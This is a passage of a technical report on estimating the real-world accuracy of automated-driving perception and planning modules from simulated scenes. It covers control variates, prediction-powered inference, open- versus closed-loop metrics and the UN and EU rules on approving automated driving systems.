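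The researchers checked the rendered images with LTF, a network trained on real data that outputs a plan and a bird's-eye-view map of drivable areas, walkways and vehicles. They scored the map by mIoU and the plan by a measure that combines collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort.

| Images | Map mIoU | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, recorded position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, recorded position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
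| Rendered, new positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering the recorded view lowered mIoU by 18% but the planning score by only 2%. Cao and colleagues conclude that the rendered images preserve the information most important for planning.

The results show that a fall in mIoU need not lead to a similar fall in planning quality, at least for this network. They are weaker evidence that the images are good enough, because LTF also receives the car's speed and recent motion, which rendering does not change and which may be sufficient for many plans. The averages also do not show whether plans changed in individual scenes, or whether LTF missed parts of walkways or whole cars.

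At the new positions the reverse happens. The mIoU is almost the same, but the planning score is 17 points lower. The researchers attribute the drop to the planner's difficulty with unfamiliar situations, since the map barely got worse. UniAD showed the same pattern in AETHER when it started 3 m off the recorded path. In both cases, a tester who looked only at the perception score would have missed the larger problem.

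### From a good plan to a good drive

The planning score in that test is itself a proxy for driving. It comes from an open-loop test, in which the system plans from a fixed input but doesn't carry out the plan. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it sees next.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results on two benchmarks for complete driving systems. NAVSIM is open-loop and uses real recordings, while Bench2Drive is closed-loop and runs in CARLA. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan by

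score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps a safe time to collision, EP its progress along the route, and C comfort.

For the eight systems with results on both benchmarks, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90. Progress alone reached 0.83 and collision avoidance only 0.45, probably because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. The older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving in a separate set of seven systems. (The paper prints a coefficient of −0.36, but its own table gives −0.14.)

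The comparison covers only eight systems, and repeated runs of the same system on Bench2Drive can differ by about five points. SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which they say brings penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because two of the systems that overtook SafeDrive had lower progress scores, and Wang and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that the version of the driving score they use omits the slow-driving penalty.

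Cao and colleagues tested a larger sample of 83 planners in the simulator nuPlan. Closed-loop results had a correlation of 0.83 with a one-stage open-loop score and 0.89 with pseudo-simulation. These planners received the true positions of all objects instead of images, so the result supports the two-stage design but does not test rendering quality.

Even when a score correlates strongly with driving performance across many systems, raising it for one system may not make that system drive better. When Zhu and colleagues trained a planner further to maximise a NAVSIM-style open-loop score, the score rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but closed-loop success fell from 84.4% to 78.1% and collisions rose from 7.8% to 12.2%. The planner tended to start each plan about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was going. Such an error barely affects the open-loop score; making the first part of human drivers' paths 1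 m/s faster changed it by less than 0.001 on average. In closed loop, however, the planner made a new plan every half second, and the car sped up a little each time.

The closed-loop test had only 90 events, half chosen because the original planner had failed there, and the same training on NAVSIM's own data improved both scores. But the mechanism is plausible wherever a score covers a whole plan and the car executes only its beginning. A speed error of the same kind could go undetected in the planning scores of 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered ones.

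## How can synthetic scores be used to estimate real accuracy?

A tester can measure the difference between synthetic and real scores by running the module on a small set of real scenes and on synthetic versions of the same scenes. There is no standard correction, because the difference depends on the module, the renderer and the scenes. Adding many more synthetic scenes, with no real counterparts, can then make the estimate of real accuracy more precise. Statisticians call a synthetic score used this way a control variate, meaning a measurement that is easier to obtain than the one of interest and rises and falls with it.

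### A small paired set and a large simulated one

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied control variates to automated driving. Their estimator uses n scenes that have both a real score F and a simulated score G, plus k further scenes that have only a simulated score G′:

estimate = mean of F − β × (mean of G − mean of G′)

The weight β depends on how closely the real and simulated scores move together. Its best value is k/(k+n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G).

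Suppose a tester wants to know a trajectory predictor's average final displacement error (FDE) in a city. On 200 paired scenes, the average is 2.1 m in reality and 2.6 m in simulation. On 5,000 further simulated scenes, the average is 2.4 m, which is 0.2 m lower than in the paired simulations and suggests that the paired scenes were slightly harder than usual. With β = 0.9, the estimated real average is 2.1 − 0.9 × (2.6 − 2.4) = 1.92 m.

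The simulator overstates the error by 0.5 m on the paired scenes, but this does not bias the estimate. If it adds 0.5 m to every error, both simulated averages rise by 0.5 m and the difference between them is still 0.2 m. If the simulator's bias varies from scene to scene, the estimate is still correct on average, provided that both sets are random samples from the same population of scenes. However, the variation makes the estimate less precise because it weakens the correlation between real and simulated scores.

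### How much precision simulation adds

With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

variance = Var(F)/n × [1 − k/(k+n) × ρ²]

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores across scenes, and Var(F)/n is the variance without simulation. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance. The table shows the effect for n = 200 and k = 5,000.

| Correlation ρ | Variance factor | Interval width, compared with real scenes alone | Real scenes needed for the same precision |
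|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 47% | 904 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 73% | 378 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 87% | 263 |

If the 200 real scenes alone gave an interval of ±0.20 m, adding simulation with a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to ±0.09 m, but a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it only to ±0.17 m.

Adding more simulated scenes soon helps very little. At a correlation of 0.9, an unlimited number would only narrow the interval from 47% to 44% of its original width. A more faithful simulator can help much more. But even with a perfect correlation, the formula gives a variance of Var(F)/(n+k), so a simulated scene never reduces the variance more than an additional real scene would.

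### 138 real scenes with the precision of 807

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real drives with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. They had 138 paired and 781 simulation-only episodes at intersections, and 75 paired and 423 simulation-only episodes on curvy roads. They estimated how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane.

| Measure | Estimate, real drives only | Estimate with simulation | Reduction in variance |
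|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance, intersections | 10.56 | 9.59 | 82.9% |
| Closest distance, curvy roads | 10.77 | 11.94 | 69.5% |
| Distance from lane centre, intersections | 0.707 | 0.692 | 81.7% |
| Distance from lane centre, curvy roads | 0.638 | 0.665 | 74.3% |

(The variances printed for the last row, 0.0038 and 0.0003, would give a reduction of 92%.)

For the closest distance at intersections, 138 real episodes combined with 781 simulated ones gave the same precision as 807 real episodes would give alone. Luo and colleagues calculated the 807 from the two variances and did not drive that many episodes. The combined set could be worth at most 919 real episodes, so the simulated episodes were almost as informative as real ones.

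Other measures may not reach the correlation of 0.995 found in this test. The closest distance to another vehicle differs greatly between a busy intersection and an empty one, and even a rough simulation of a recorded drive would reproduce most of that difference. But whether a detector finds a particular pedestrian may depend on details that the simulator renders badly.

Simulation helped less in the other experiments in the paper. One used open-loop tests, which take little compute, to estimate closed-loop results in the nuPlan simulator. For ADE near long vehicles, the correlation between the two was 0.79, and 350 paired tests gave the same precision as 715 closed-loop tests alone. For the share of intersection scenes with a time to collision below one second, the correlation was only about 0.43. In a test of a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced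 the variance by 0.3%.

When the correlation is low, the researchers train a small network on some of the pairs to predict the real score from the simulated score and features of the scene. For the robot, this raised the correlation to 0.62 but used 50 of the 200 pairs. The paper equates the benefit to 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the pairs used for training. The variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to about 6% more real tests.

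### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a closely related statistical method for combining a few correct labels with many machine predictions. It averages the predictions over a large unlabelled dataset, then corrects that average by the mean prediction error on a small labelled set. In simulation testing, the simulated score serves as the prediction and the real score as the label.

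The basic form of the method fixes β at 1, which can widen the interval instead of narrowing it. If simulated scores vary as much as real ones, n is 200 and k is 5,000, a correlation of 0.9 shrinks the interval to 49% of the width obtained from real scores alone. A correlation of 0.5 widens it to 102%, so a tester would do better to ignore the simulation.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used the method to test robot arms and needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials. Their intervals are valid even for small samples, whereas the usual formula relies on an approximation that improves with sample size. They also describe a case in which the simulation differed too much from reality to be useful.

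### Which scenes the estimate covers

The extra simulated scenes must come from the same distribution as the paired ones. Suppose the simulator adds 0.5 m to the FDE by day and 1.5 m at night. If all 200 paired scenes are in daytime but half of the 5,000 extra ones are at night, the average bias is 0.5 m in the paired set and 1 m in the large set. With β = 0.9, the estimate is 0.45 m too high. Adding more simulated scenes of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

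This condition rules out the scenes that testers most want to simulate. If a tester adds 1,000 invented scenes of children running out from behind vans, the simulated average no longer describes ordinary traffic. Testers can correct for such additions if they know how often the event really occurs. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic, then weights each by its real probability divided by its probability in the test. An event that occurs in one in 10,000 real scenes but one in ten test scenes would get a weight of 0.001.

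The experiments took place entirely in simulation, so the weights correct the mix of events but not the difference between simulation and reality. Correcting that difference would require paired real and simulated examples of the rare event, and 200 ordinary scenes are unlikely to include one.

The renderer can also limit what the estimate covers. For example, an estimate from the scenes that Lindström and colleagues rendered would apply only to daytime driving without heavy rain. Luo and colleagues point out that their method estimates the average, which can hide unreliable performance in particular conditions.

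### When synthetic scenes save work for a module test

Luo and colleagues wanted to know how a new driving system would behave on the road, which an old recording cannot show. However, a recording is often enough to test an object detector. If a tester has labelled recordings of 5,000 extra scenes, running the detector on them is simpler and more accurate than rendering the scenes again.

Synthetic scenes are useful when existing recordings do not show what the module will see. Suppose a company moves its front camera from the windscreen to the roof. It could re-render thousands of old drives from the new position, record and label a few hundred new scenes with the real camera, and render those scenes too. The new scenes would have to be a random sample of the same kind of driving as the old ones. The company could keep the paired real and rendered images, but it would have to run each new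 version of the detector on them and recalculate the correction. This is because detectors with almost the same mAP on real images, such as PETR and BEVFormer, can lose very different amounts of accuracy on rendered ones.

The closest published result to a module score is for a planner. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) estimated the planner's average FDE after three seconds in Germany from limited German test results, earlier results from the United States, and camera images and vehicle motion from 86,848 further German clips. The method needs no pairs. A network learns to predict a scene's score, and the German test results correct its errors. This reduced the variance by 15 to 20%, which narrows the interval by 8 to 11%. However, the additional test results came from the United States, not from synthetic scenes.

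### Why mAP needs a different calculation

The Sim2Val estimator works on averages of scores from separate scenes. ADE and FDE are such averages, but mAP is not, because the tester pools the boxes from all images before ranking them.

Suppose two images contain one car each. In the first, the detector reports the car with a confidence of 0.9 and a false positive with a confidence of 0.5. In the second, it reports only the car, with a confidence of 0.3. Each image has an AP of 1 on its own, because the correct box ranks first. When the detections from both images are pooled, the false positive ranks above the second car, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83.

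One solution is to estimate the counts behind the score. For recall at a fixed confidence threshold, the tester can use the paired and simulated scenes to estimate how many objects per image are found and how many are labelled, then divide the first number by the second. If the estimates are 1.6 pedestrians found and 2.0 labelled per image, the estimated recall is 0.8. Pooled IoU can be estimated the same way from pixel counts. For AP, the tester would repeat the calculation at many thresholds and build the precision-recall curve from the results.

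Resampling the test images can provide the confidence interval. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the organisers of a contest that included object detection did this. They drew N images at random from the N test images, allowing repeats, and recomputed the score. They repeated this many times and took the interval from the spread of the scores.

Neighbouring frames of a drive are nearly identical, so drawing them separately would make the interval too narrow. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents in beach videos, resamples its 71 test videos whole because models tend to succeed or fail on an entire video. A driving tester could likewise resample whole drives, keeping each real drive together with its synthetic copy, and recompute this estimate each time:

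mAP estimate = real mAP − β × (simulated mAP on paired drives − simulated mAP on extra drives)

This combination is plausible but untested. No published study appears to have applied control variates or prediction-powered inference to mAP or pooled IoU.

Researchers have used prediction-powered inference for simpler scores. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) applies it to search systems, where the method fits directly because scores are averages over separate queries. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, 2024) combines many AI-generated labels with a few human labels, and uses the human labels to measure and remove the bias in the AI-generated ones.

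*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) estimates a detector's mAP from its outputs, without labels. Its typical error for vehicles was 5.0 points, compared with 7.7 to 9.3 for three older methods. This error is still too large to distinguish between two good detectors, and the tester cannot correct it without a labelled sample.

Labelling real data more efficiently may be easier than estimating real accuracy from synthetic scores. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) group images by how well they expect the model to do on them, then sample from every group. On some image datasets, this was ten times as efficient as choosing images at random. For segmentation, *From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022) estimates IoU from labels on 50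 points per image. In a test of 15 methods on 500 images, these estimates differed from the IoU from full labels about as much as the latter differs between test sets.

### Ranking models

A developer who only has to choose between models can use a synthetic test that ranks them correctly, without knowing their real accuracy. One way to judge synthetic data, described in the survey *Synthetic Data* (2022), is to rank a set of models on synthetic and on real data and see how well the rankings match.

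The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For m models without ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (m × (m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. For the three detectors that Lindström and colleagues ran on real images and renderings, the only change was that PETR and BEVFormer swapped places. Σd² is therefore 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The formula takes no account of the fact that the two were only 0.2 points apart on real images.

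Rank correlations from a few models are weak evidence. A synthetic test has a one in six chance of ranking three models correctly by luck, but only a one in 120 chance with five. The choice of models also matters, because a synthetic test can separate a very poor detector from an excellent one and still fail to show which of two similar versions is better. *Synthetic Data* suggests adding small variations of each model to the comparison, which is closer to the choices developers face.

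With paired scenes, a developer can also estimate the difference between two versions directly. For each scene, F is the new version's real error minus the old version's, and G is the same difference in simulation. The resulting interval shows how much better or worse the new version is likely to be. But the correlation between F and G may be much lower than the correlation between one version's real and simulated errors. A hard scene usually raises both versions' errors, in reality and in simulation, and subtracting one version's error from the other's removes much of that shared variation.

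### What authorities ask for

Authorities approve vehicles and their automated driving systems, not individual detectors or predictors. The United Nations developed its New Assessment/Test Method for this purpose, and Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* says it is part of the groundwork for the new UN rules on automated driving. The method includes a credibility assessment for simulation, in which a manufacturer has to show what its simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, that its models and software are sound, that the people using it are competent, and that it suits the intended purpose.

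EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, takes a similar approach. According to its preamble on EUR-Lex, the regulation sets criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, in particular those from "virtual toolchains".

The UN rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries can turn into national law, and UN Regulation No. 185, which covers vehicle approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed global regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, along with a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can drive safely. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposed amendment from June 2026 that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

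Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the new framework on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

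None of these rules appears to set a minimum mAP, IoU or maximum displacement error. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft global regulation by the law firm Sidley, says the draft relies on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. A manufacturer could include a paired estimate of its detector's recall in its safety case, but would still have to explain why that recall is high enough.

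An authority can test detection without a module score, as in the EU's new rules for automated valet parking. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Testers place an object of that size in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or on a ramp. The car must detect the object, stop before reaching it, and continue once the path is clear. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.
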